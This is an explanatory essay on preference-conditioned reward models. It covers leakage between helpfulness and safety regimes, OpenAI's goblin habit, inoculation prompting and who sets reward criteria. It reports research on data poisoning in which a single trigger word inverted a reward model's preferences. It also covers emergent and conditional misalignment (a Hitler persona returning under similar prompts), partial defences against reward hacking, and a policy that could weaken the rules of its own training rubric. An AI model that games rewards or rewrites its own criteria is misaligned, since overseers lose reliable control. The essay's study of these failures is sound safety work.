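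If the prohibition shares a group with three of the content criteria and the other six form two groups of three, the full answer drops to 0.6. The partial answer gets 0.7 if both omissions fall in the same group of three, but only 0.4 if they fall in different groups of three. Putting all ten criteria into one group would give both answers zero and leave the policy nothing to learn from. When the medical experiment used a single group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of replies likewise received identical rewards.

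## Leakage between preference regimes

A reward model can respond to its condition while another criterion still affects its scores. For example, a reply's rating under "prefer the safer reply" might depend partly on how helpful the reply is. Leakage can also occur in shared weights, when training on one kind of preference changes parts of the network that the other kind also uses. Even if every score is right, leakage can occur in the policy when a habit that earned reward under one condition appears under others.

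### How much leakage changes a ranking

For two regimes, a simple measure is the share e of the score that comes from the wrong criterion:

score = (1 − e) · (the regime's own criterion) + e · (the other criterion).

This is an illustration, since real leakage may differ between replies. The table shows the scores for the question about cleaning products under the safety condition. The last two columns give the optimal policy with the drift penalty of 0.1 and the even starting policy used earlier.

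| e | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Policy gives partial answer | Policy refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 21% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 35% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 52% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 69% | 15% |

The refusal stops ranking first once e exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Under the helpfulness condition, the full answer stops ranking first once e exceeds 1/3. These thresholds correspond to the weighted sum h + v·s at v = 2.5 and v = 0.5 respectively, so leakage is in effect an unintended fixed weight.

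At e = 0.2, the scores under the safety condition still rank all three replies correctly, so a test of pairwise accuracy would not detect the leakage. Yet the policy refuses 64% of the time instead of 88%. To detect leakage this small, developers would have to measure the score gaps. For example, the gap between the refusal and the full answer shrinks from 0.8 to 0.8 · (1 − 2e) = 0.48.

Each regime can have its own e. If the two values add up to 1, the scores are identical under both conditions, as if the model ignored the condition. Some judges did this in the tests with unusual instructions.

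Leakage doesn't always make the outcome worse. Leakage of 0.3 produces the partial answer, which many developers would prefer here. But a developer who asked for the safest reply didn't get it, and anyone who wants the compromise can ask for it in the condition.

### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova studied leakage in shared weights. They trained reward models from six small language models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2), separately on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, and both combined. Three random seeds for each combination gave 54 reward models, which they tested on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks.

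The main measure is retention, the percentage of test items the mixed model got right among those that at least one of the two single-objective models got right. It averaged 57% on the helpfulness tasks and 62% on the harmlessness tasks. Retention was highest for simple behaviour, at 96% on one set of standard instruction-following comparisons and 87% on refusals of offensive requests. It was only about 25% on most of the adversarial tests, where the worse reply looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction.

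These figures overstate the harm from mixing. When the two single-objective models choose opposite replies in a pair, one of them must be right, so a mixed model's error on that pair always counts against it. The accuracy figures, in per cent, show a different result.

| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All helpfulness tasks, average | 44 | 51 | 50 |
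| All harmlessness tasks, average | 71 | 31 | 61 |
| XSTest, requests to refuse | 99 | 12 | 86 |
| XSTest, requests to answer | 6 | 91 | 64 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 96 | 0 | 42 |
| One adversarial helpfulness test | 74 | 23 | 21 |

Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data lowered scores by about one point on helpfulness and ten on harmlessness. On XSTest, which includes both safe and unsafe requests, the mixed models averaged 75%, while each specialist averaged just over 50% because it nearly always preferred the same kind of reply. Leakage was clearest in the test on dangerous requests, where adding helpfulness data cut accuracy from 96% to 42%.

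The adversarial test in the last row is meant to measure helpfulness, but the harmlessness models did far better on it than the helpfulness models. A system that sent each request to the matching specialist would therefore have failed this test too, so low retention on it is not good evidence against sharing a network.

Even when the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores. Leakage would have this effect, but so would ordinary uncertainty.

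#### Inside the network

To find the neurons behind these results, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons in each reward model with the highest average activation on the data for its objective. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets shared about 50% of their combined neurons, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers.

Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. For the helpfulness models, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and suppresses the other.

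A simpler explanation may be that damaging the models made their scores noisier, which would move accuracy towards what guessing would give, whether or not the neurons suppress anything. Nearly every change was in that direction. For instance, the harmlessness models fell from 99% to 71% on the XSTest requests that should be refused and rose from 6% to 33% on those that should be answered.

In the mixed models, the shared neurons mattered most. Setting them to zero lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons linked to only one objective lowered scores by at most 1.2. The way the team chose the neurons may partly explain this, since a neuron that is highly active on both kinds of data may simply be active on most text.

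The best evidence of conflict comes from activation patching. The team copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness model into the mixed model, then did the same with a harmlessness model. A task scored +1 if the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with +0.09. So the two changes tended to have opposite effects on harmlessness tasks, but there was little sign of this on helpfulness tasks.

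Opposite pushes are not necessarily a fault. For example, if a neuron detects precise quantities in a reply about cleaning products, a good reward model should count them in the reply's favour under a helpfulness condition and against it under a safety condition. The conflict arises because the mixed models have to use one setting for both. A condition in the prompt might let the network use the same neuron in two ways, but none of the 54 models had one, so whether it would separate the regimes is untested there.

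The other limit is model size. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model lost much less than their smallest when they put more weight on harmlessness, so results from GPT-2 and SmolLM2 may overstate the interference in a modern reward model. A direct test would repeat the experiment on a larger model and add a fourth group, trained on both datasets with a prompt that names the objective.

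### A switch made of text

A prompt-conditioned reward model is supposed to reverse some of its rankings when the few words that specify the objective change, but changes to other words may also wrongly reverse them.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines ordinary reward models, without conditions, for reversals of this kind. It calls a reward model unstable on a pair if the model ranks the two replies correctly and then ranks them the other way after an edit that keeps their substance and leaves people's preference unchanged. In symbols, with a tilde for the edited text,

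r(x, better) > r(x, worse), but r(x̃, better~) < r(x̃, worse~).

Some of the edits paraphrased the replies, and others only added a label to each reply. In one example, the two replies answered a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The reward model preferred the incorrect answer after the correct one was labeled as something that might be misleading and the incorrect one was labeled as helpful and safe. In the most extreme case, someone had tampered with the training data, and a single meaningless word in the prompt inverted the reward model's preferences.

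The researchers searched for edits that reversed the model's rankings, so their examples prove that such reversals exist but not that they are common. They also found a partial remedy. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into many separate features, they saw that the reversing edits activated an unusual set of features. Suppressing or correcting those features greatly reduced the wrong rankings without retraining the reward model.

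The edits to the replies are a problem for every design in this comparison, including separate reward models. The tampered prompt matters especially for prompt-conditioned models because it works the same way as a condition, with a word before the reply reversing the ranking. Training on reversed pairs deliberately teaches a reward model to make such reversals, and developers then rely on it having learned the meaning of the condition, not just a few telltale words.

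Rewording a condition without changing its meaning might still change how strongly it affects the scores. In the running example, a rewording that raised e from 0.2 to 0.3 would be enough to replace the refusal with the partial answer at the top of the safety ranking. Weng and colleagues' judges changed some verdicts when a policy's exceptions moved to another place in the text, which suggests that this is a realistic worry for small models. Text outside the condition might also act like a condition, since the network reads the condition, the request and the reply as one sequence. The labels in the Declaration of Independence example seem to work in roughly this way, by indicating how the reward model should score the reply.

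Developers can check for misread conditions by scoring the same replies under several paraphrases of each condition. To check for misleading replies, they can put words from one condition into requests and replies scored under another. No published test of a prompt-conditioned reward model appears to do both. Using separate reward models with a router in ordinary code prevents misread conditions, but a reply can still mislead the model that scores it.

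### A reward for one personality

Leakage in the policy is easier to find in real products. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could select. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and nerdy, and a reward used only with that prompt encouraged the style.

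In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to favour replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over replies to the same task without them. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

So the policy had learned to tell the conditions apart, but the habit still spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. As an illustration, if training doubled the rate from 4% to 8% with the prompt, it would also have about doubled the rate without it, from 0.05% to 0.1%.

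This suggests measuring leakage in the policy by g, the share of a change in log probability learned under one condition that also appears under another. At g = 0 none of the change carries over, and at g = 1 all of it does. If a rare word's frequency grows by the same proportion under both conditions, g is close to 1. This was the case for the goblins, even though the two conditions still produced very different numbers of them.

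Training on the model's own outputs probably made the leakage worse. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. By then OpenAI had retired the personality, removed the reward and begun filtering the data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before the company found the cause. OpenAI eventually added an instruction about the creatures to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent.

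OpenAI did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence for leakage is the timing and the comparison of rates, which both fit that explanation well. Stray mentions of goblins do little harm, and people noticed them because the word is rare. A small shift in caution or flattery could spread the same way and be much harder to spot.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that when a reward favours breaking the rules in one context, the behaviour spreads only partly to neighbouring contexts. They also found that earlier training on a written character slows the model's learning of this behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

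### Training under a prompt that asks for the fault

Some developers now use a condition in the policy's prompt to limit how far an unwanted behaviour spreads. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts to perform the behaviour, such as exploiting a badly written test, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Anthropic has used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

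*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal account of why this should help. It measures how much likelier the instruction makes a reply y, before any training:

A(y) = log P(y | request with instruction) − log P(y | request alone).

Training on the same replies with the instruction present subtracts λ · A(y) from the reward left for the policy to fit, where λ is the strength of the drift penalty. The instruction already produces much of the behaviour, so training has less to change.

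Suppose a faulty reward pushes the policy to give the full answer about cleaning products 95% of the time. Without an instruction to leave nothing out, the starting policy gives that answer a third of the time, so training has to raise the answer's log odds by 3.64. With the instruction, the starting policy might already give it 90% of the time, so training has to add only 0.75. Even if that entire change carries over to requests without the instruction, the policy gives the full answer there 51% of the time instead of 95%.

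#### Where the boundary lies

The model can still produce the unwanted behaviour under the training prompt, which raises the question of what else triggers it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this with supervised fine-tuning in *Conditional misalignment*. They built on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

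One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question came in a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies in that format. Of ten models trained with an inoculation prompt, seven did so in at most 1% of replies when tested without a system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the figure to close to 100%.

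The persona also returned under prompts that shared only part of the inoculation prompt's wording. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character, but even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", had some of the same effect. Results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for one prompt. A second inoculation prompt with different wording worked much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

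Other ways of containing the misalignment had similar limits. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of their standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 ordinary examples after the insecure code reduced the rate with the template to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the template.

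In reinforcement learning, unlike in these experiments, the policy trains on replies it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own answers. Under the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Misaligned answers disappeared under the similar and opposite prompts. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

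Other work from the autumn of 2026 points the same way:

- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a newly created token to mark the unwanted behaviour. The behaviour was reachable without the token, and often persisted when the prompt negated it or replaced it with ordinary synonyms.
- *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a suppressed behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state close to the one it had been in during training. This predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning, although the study covered only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and its evidence is correlational.

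The result about opposite instructions is the most troubling one for anyone who plans to control a policy with conditions. A policy trained under "prefer the more helpful reply, even if it is risky" might treat "avoid risky replies" as a similar context because both mention risk. Fine-tuning on a single fixed prompt makes this more likely, since the data include no examples of what the prompt does not cover.

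*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to supply that missing information. It keeps 5% of the training examples free of the unwanted trait and pairs them with prompts that don't ask for it. Varied prompts led to less leakage on average than one standard prompt, with no clear difference in how well the model kept the wanted traits. The benefit of variety was uncertain for one unwanted trait, dangerous medical advice. The same idea should apply to a policy trained under several preference regimes, where examples of each regime under many wordings would show where one ends and the next begins.

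Inoculation also works less well in reinforcement learning, the setting that matters most here. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking, and other work that attributes part of its effect to training under *any* fixed prompt.

### When too little carries over

Developers often want training to spread. If an assistant is honest only in conversations like those in its training data, its training has spread too little, the opposite of the problem with the goblins. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a misalignment test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. This made the test less informative without making the model much safer. Training on stories about AIs acting admirably and documents about the constitution that sets out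 how Claude should behave generalized further.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In those cases, g would be close to zero for traits that developers want to see everywhere.

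So the same company can have too much spread from one reward and too little from another, and nobody can yet reliably predict which to expect. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to forecast such effects. The organisers fine-tuned models to have more or less of each of 24 traits and measured how all the others changed. The best forecast had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the results. When blank forecasts counted as predictions of no change, the best was a method based on human psychology, which scored 0.30. The highest possible score was about 0.85. These forecasts were better than chance but too weak to replace measurement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could eventually make predictions more reliable.

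### Do separate reward models escape leakage?

Using separate networks prevents interference through shared neurons. It also prevents leakage between their scores if each model is trained only on labels for one criterion. Llama 2's reward models did not quite meet that condition, because each was trained on some of the other's data, an overlap Meta found useful. ArmoRM's heads are less protected from leakage because they all take their input from one frozen network.

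Even with separate reward models, the policy is usually a single network that learns from every reward. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins still spread to responses without that prompt. A separate reward model for that personality would have had the same result if it also favored mentions of creatures.

Combining the measures e and g shows how much separation helps. Suppose the policy reads the condition, training covers the helpfulness and safety conditions equally, and a share g of what the policy learns under each condition carries over to the other. With separate reward models and no leakage in the scores, its behaviour under the safety condition follows s + g · h. At g = 0.2, with the same drift penalty and starting policy as before, it refuses 73% of the time instead of 88%.

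If a shared reward model adds leakage of e = 0.2 in both regimes, the policy's behaviour under the safety condition follows

(0.8s + 0.2h) + 0.2 · (0.8h + 0.2s) = 0.84s + 0.36h.

The partial answer now scores 0.804 and the refusal 0.792, so the partial answer ranks first. Neither source of leakage alone would have changed the order. Separate reward models remove one of the two sources, which is enough here to keep the refusal first. But with g above 0.4, the partial answer would rank first even with perfect scores.

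To remove the other source, developers would need to separate the policies as well. They could train a full copy for each regime or, with less compute, a small set of extra weights that the system switches on for one regime. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* mentions a related variant of inoculation that replaces the prompt with a frozen set of extra weights. Users can't switch these weights on by typing, and the variant's developers report fewer surprising triggers. Separate policies also share less of what they learn, including things that developers want them to share.

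## Who sets the conditions and weights

Someone has to choose the criteria for a reward model, even one that follows them perfectly, with no leakage. Each design in this comparison includes at least one choice about how much to value safety, which may be expressed as a number, a sentence, a list of risky requests or an instruction to annotators.

### Where the choice sits in each design

Most changes require retraining the policy with reinforcement learning, so the last column lists only what else a developer needs.

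| Decision | Who usually makes it | Who can see it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation guidelines | The developer, with annotators filling the gaps | The developer and the annotators, unless the developer publishes them | New labels and a new reward model |
| Fixed weight or threshold | The research team | Readers of the technical report, if it gives the number | One edited number |
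| Flag on risky requests | The research team, or a classifier it trained | Usually only the developer | New flags or a new classifier |
| Weights from a learned gate | Annotators, through their choices between replies | Anyone who can run the reward model | New preference pairs and a retrained gate |
| Limit on cost | The research team, with annotators fixing the zero point | Readers of the technical report | One edited number |
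| Text of a condition | The developer, or a model that writes criteria | Anyone who can read the reward model's prompt | An edited text |
| Router that picks the condition | The developer | Usually only the developer | An edited lookup rule |

Any of these can determine what a parent who asks about cleaning products reads. The refusal ranks above the partial answer if a fixed weight on safety rises above 2.5, if a gate gives helpfulness a weight below 0.29, if someone flags the request under Llama 2's rule, or if a router sends it to a safety prompt. With a limit on average cost, refusals start to appear once the limit drops below −0.2. A well-explained refusal can also rank first if the guidelines have annotators count a clear explanation of the danger as help.

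A less visible decision can matter more than a prominent one. Meta published Llama 2's threshold but not the list of flagged requests, although a flag can change which reply scores highest. Annotation is even harder to inspect when annotators get little guidance. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so there was no set definition for outsiders to examine.

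### Developers' published priorities

Some developers now publish their priorities. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Comments from outside the company have led to many changes, but outsiders have no vote.

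The Spec gives each policy and instruction a level of authority, and it settles most conflicts in favor of the higher level. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a roast, but can't override the safety rule against helping someone make a bomb. The top-level rules work like a gate, since no amount of helpfulness can make up for breaking one. For grey areas, the Spec lists considerations without weights, so the model has to balance them. An agent should avoid irreversible actions, for example, but also finish its task quickly.

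It is less clear how these priorities reach the reward. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec and tests them against it, but calls the document "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec leaves out the training recipe, so readers can learn which instruction should take priority, but not which reward models, weights or conditions OpenAI used. The paper on safe-completions gives a more concrete link for GPT-5, whose safety score measured compliance with a content policy.

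Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of principles drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice and other organisations' proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used it as a baseline. One of the constitution's principles reads "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful." In Constitutional AI, a language model compares two replies under such a principle, and its choices become the labels for a reward model. Anthropic has since also trained models directly on documents about its constitution, using the text as training material as well as a standard for scoring.

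Microsoft published its own draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it in an interview with Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). THE Journal, a magazine on educational technology, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that Microsoft had not yet used it in training. The 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

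A ranking resolves only conflicts between the things it ranks. Putting human control first settles what a model should do when someone orders it to stop halfway through a job, but it helps little with the question about cleaning products, because none of the three replies threatens anyone's control over the model.

### What operators and users can change

Companies that build products on a model, often called operators, can adjust some of its behaviour through a system prompt, and users can adjust some of it by asking. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) separated fixed rules from defaults that operators and users can override. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, gave the order of authority as OpenAI, then the operator, then the user.

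The model may change its default tone or format when it infers from context that a user wants something different, but only an explicit instruction overrides the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. For example, a user who writes casually may get a casual reply without asking for one, while a user who wants a one-sided essay has to ask for it. OpenAI requires an explicit request because it keeps the change visible.

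Whether a rule is fixed or a default can matter more than how it is worded. Suppose a company that trains industrial safety officers wants full answers about cleaning products, including quantities and conditions. If those details are left out by default, the company can unlock them in its system prompt, but if a fixed rule excludes them, then however good the company's reason, only the developer can unlock them.

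All of these permissions apply to the policy's prompt. Operators and users don't edit the condition in the reward model's prompt, which is normally used during training, before they have access to the policy. They can only choose among behaviours that training has made available, which is why Controllable Safety Alignment had to train its policies to accept new safety requirements.

### Asking the public

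Huang and colleagues tested whether the public could write the principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and requests that training on principles could not meet.

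To choose among the rest, they sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A statement accepted by 90% of one group and 50% of the other scores only 0.45. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement reaches if 85% of each group agrees. The researchers chose this cut-off because it yielded 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, and they wanted a list of similar length so that training would run as usual.

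*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the product lets either group block a statement the other likes. But a minority spread evenly across both groups has no such protection. If 10% of each group rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement scores 0.81 and goes in.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging also sets weights, because training draws principles from the list and an idea that appears twice has twice the influence. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. In the public constitution, an idea counted once even if many people had submitted it separately. Huang and colleagues mention that each principle could instead be drawn in proportion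 to its support, so that votes would determine the weights.

They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two texts overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The resulting model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability. Scores on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%) were practically the same. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness they gave Anthropic's constitution a lead of 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was barely significant. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but its text treats it as harmlessness.)

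The behaviour changed in ways that fit the text. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles.

They also had the public vote on principles one at a time and didn't ask how to trade one against another. In Constitutional AI, the reward model isn't given the principle behind each label, so the principles become hidden context. As with other pooled labels, the reward model can then favor whichever side of the cleaning-products question has more principles on the list, even though nobody voted on that balance.

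Later efforts have given the public different roles. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) combines public input with expert judgement. OpenAI collects comments on its Spec, and Microsoft AI opened its draft code to public consultation. The company decides which comments to adopt in a consultation, whereas the statements in the Polis exercise were selected by a formula that researchers had picked.

### Criteria written by models

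Some systems leave part of the choice to a model. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles for each judgement, and several systems from 2026 go further by letting a model set weights or revise a lasting list of criteria.

CARE, a method for training emotional-support chatbots, does the first. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that reads the conversation before each reply and divides the weight among understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them act. It also writes detailed criteria for each of the three. Someone who has just described a loss might mainly need acknowledgement, and may later want help with what to do next.

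People still shape these weights. The researchers fixed the three headings and trained the generator on what users prefer, using 2,800 pairs of replies, each judged by three people. They also rewarded it for giving the most weight to the kind of support that appeared most often in the preferred reply. The generator stays frozen while the policy trains, so the policy can't push it towards easier criteria. On EMPA, a test of empathy, the best earlier method scored 28.1 and CARE scored 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the scores were 25.4 and 38.4. CARE's three headings come from the work that introduced EMPA, which may explain some of the gain.

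*AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) lets a reward agent edit its own list of criteria. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervises a coding agent in data science competitions. It inspects the coding agent's files, runs checks on them and reports which criteria the work fails. It gives this feedback while the coding agent works and doesn't train a policy. The reward agent starts with 19 criteria, most of which a model distilled from earlier runs, and keeps a separate list for each competition. It must run and record a check for a new criterion before adding it, and must record a reason for retiring an old one.

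Across four sets of runs, the reward agent added 177 criteria, updated one and retired none. Naik and colleagues point out that the agent has no measure of whether a criterion helps, so it has little basis for dropping any. The additions were still useful, since freezing the list lowered the coding agent's average leaderboard percentile from 36.1 to 31.8 on the harder competitions.

A list of criteria that only grows would be a problem in a training reward that averages them, because each addition reduces the weight of the others. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a model adds ten more, a ban on giving quantities drops from a tenth of the reward to a twentieth, even though the ban itself hasn't changed. *AdaPRA* avoids this by rating the importance of each criterion and reporting failures one by one.

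In the most circular arrangement, *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the policy edits the criteria for its own training. The method uses DPO, so there is no separate reward model. During training on preference pairs, the policy's prompt includes a rubric less and less often until the rubric is gone. The policy then reviews its failures, identifies those the rubric doesn't cover, and proposes changes to the rubric.

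The policy cannot change the preference pairs, their labels, the loss or the eight qualities that the rubric describes. A fixed program checks each edit the policy proposes and accepts it only if it cites evidence, keeps certain core wording and is small. In the main test, the policy tightened the clause on factual grounding so that "common knowledge" had to be explicitly sourced, which added seven words. It also tried to rewrite the clause on verification, but the program rejected that edit because it removed part of the core wording.

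The accepted edit had little effect. Compared with further training on the old rubric, it raised the MT-Bench score from 6.42 to 6.83, while scores on three other benchmarks fell by 0.25 points or less. The policy's feedback had also come from questions that overlapped with the test.

These checks examine the form of an edit more than its purpose. A policy that keeps losing marks for giving quantities in its answers about cleaning products could propose changing "avoid quantities" to "avoid unnecessary quantities". The edit adds one word, removes none and cites real failures, but it weakens the rule. Chen and colleagues warn that a policy's interpretation of its own failures can reinforce its biases, and they recommend reviewing proposed changes before use.

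### Is a written condition more accountable than a weight?

The main argument for written criteria is that people can read them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contends that a constitution makes a model's values much easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. For example, one of the three goals in the Model Spec's preamble is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate. Readers may well object to a company's interests appearing there, and they can because the text is public. The same interest would be much harder to find in a set of 19 learned weights.

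Part of this advantage comes from publishing the text. A developer could publish its annotation guidelines or keep a reward model's prompt secret, so comparing a published constitution with unpublished guidelines overstates the difference between the two methods.

Text can also be too vague to hold anyone to. OpenAI argues that the instruction to "be helpful and safe" would leave every decision about what to refuse to the model and give people nothing specific to argue over. Narrower principles help somewhat. Research summarised in *C3AI* (2025) found that a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific ones gave finer control.

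Even specific principles usually leave out how much each one counts. When Cao and colleagues gave judges a list of criteria without priorities, each judge in effect supplied its own weights. Numerical weights are exact, but a weight of 1 on safety means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the scale of the scores or how annotators defined safety. Likewise, a cost limit of "at most −3" is meaningful only to someone who knows the cost model. A priority rule such as "reject any reply that gives quantities, then prefer the more helpful" is better than unranked principles or numbers, because an ordinary reader can see both the values and their order.

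The more serious objection is that reading a rule doesn't show that the model obeys it. In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. OpenAI says that its production models don't fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind the text, teach something that contradicts it, miss unusual situations, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. In March 2026 the company released a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each, and reported that newer models broadly did better than older ones. A few examples can expose a rule that a model plainly ignores, but they are weak evidence of how it behaves in rare cases.

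A prompt's text can omit much of what its reward favours. Even a careful reading of the Nerdy prompt would not have revealed that its reward favoured goblins, and people found the problem only in the model's behaviour.

Testers can show that a model has violated a written prohibition, but it is not obvious what would count as violating a weight of 0.4. The written rule is best read as evidence of what the developer intended. To find out whether the model follows it, someone also has to check the model's behaviour.

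### Whoever holds the prompt

Conditions are easy to edit, which is also a risk. Meta's two reward models drew on 1.4 million comparisons, and a new objective would have needed new guidelines and many annotators, any of whom might have asked what it was for. Yu and colleagues trained a policy with 2,000 requests and one written principle, without new preference labels. Someone with access to that principle could have replaced it with "prefer replies that favour the company's products" without needing to tell more than a few people.

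Weights are just as easy to change as prompts. Raising the weight on safety from 1 to 3 takes a single keystroke and changes the preferred response to the cleaning-products question from the partial answer to the refusal. But a weight can only shift the balance between objectives that someone has already labelled, while a prompt can introduce a new one. The risk is therefore greater with a prompt-conditioned reward model that accepts arbitrary criteria.

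Reward models also have default values that partly resist perverse instructions. This resistance shouldn't be relied on, because developers are working to make reward models follow their conditions more faithfully and will remove it if they succeed.

Companies can publicly commit to limits on their own choices. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The first promise doesn't cover products that other companies build on its models, which fall under its usage policies instead. The second covers training, where a biased reward would affect the model, but outsiders can't inspect the rewards to check whether OpenAI keeps the promise.

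Another option is to fix the values during training so that no later prompt can change them. InternLM2 comes close, since its users never see the reward model's conditions. Fixing the values protects users from a malicious operator, but it also stops the company that trains safety officers from getting the answer it needs, and it leaves the developer in full control. OpenAI gives a related reason for having models follow instructions within limits. If it trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

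The simplest protection for the prompts used in training is probably a record of changes. OpenAI publishes the Spec as open source, so anyone can compare one version with the next. Developers could keep the same kind of history for every condition given to a reward model, including who approved each edit, and show it to an auditor. An auditor who found the line about the company's products could see what was wrong without understanding the reward model.
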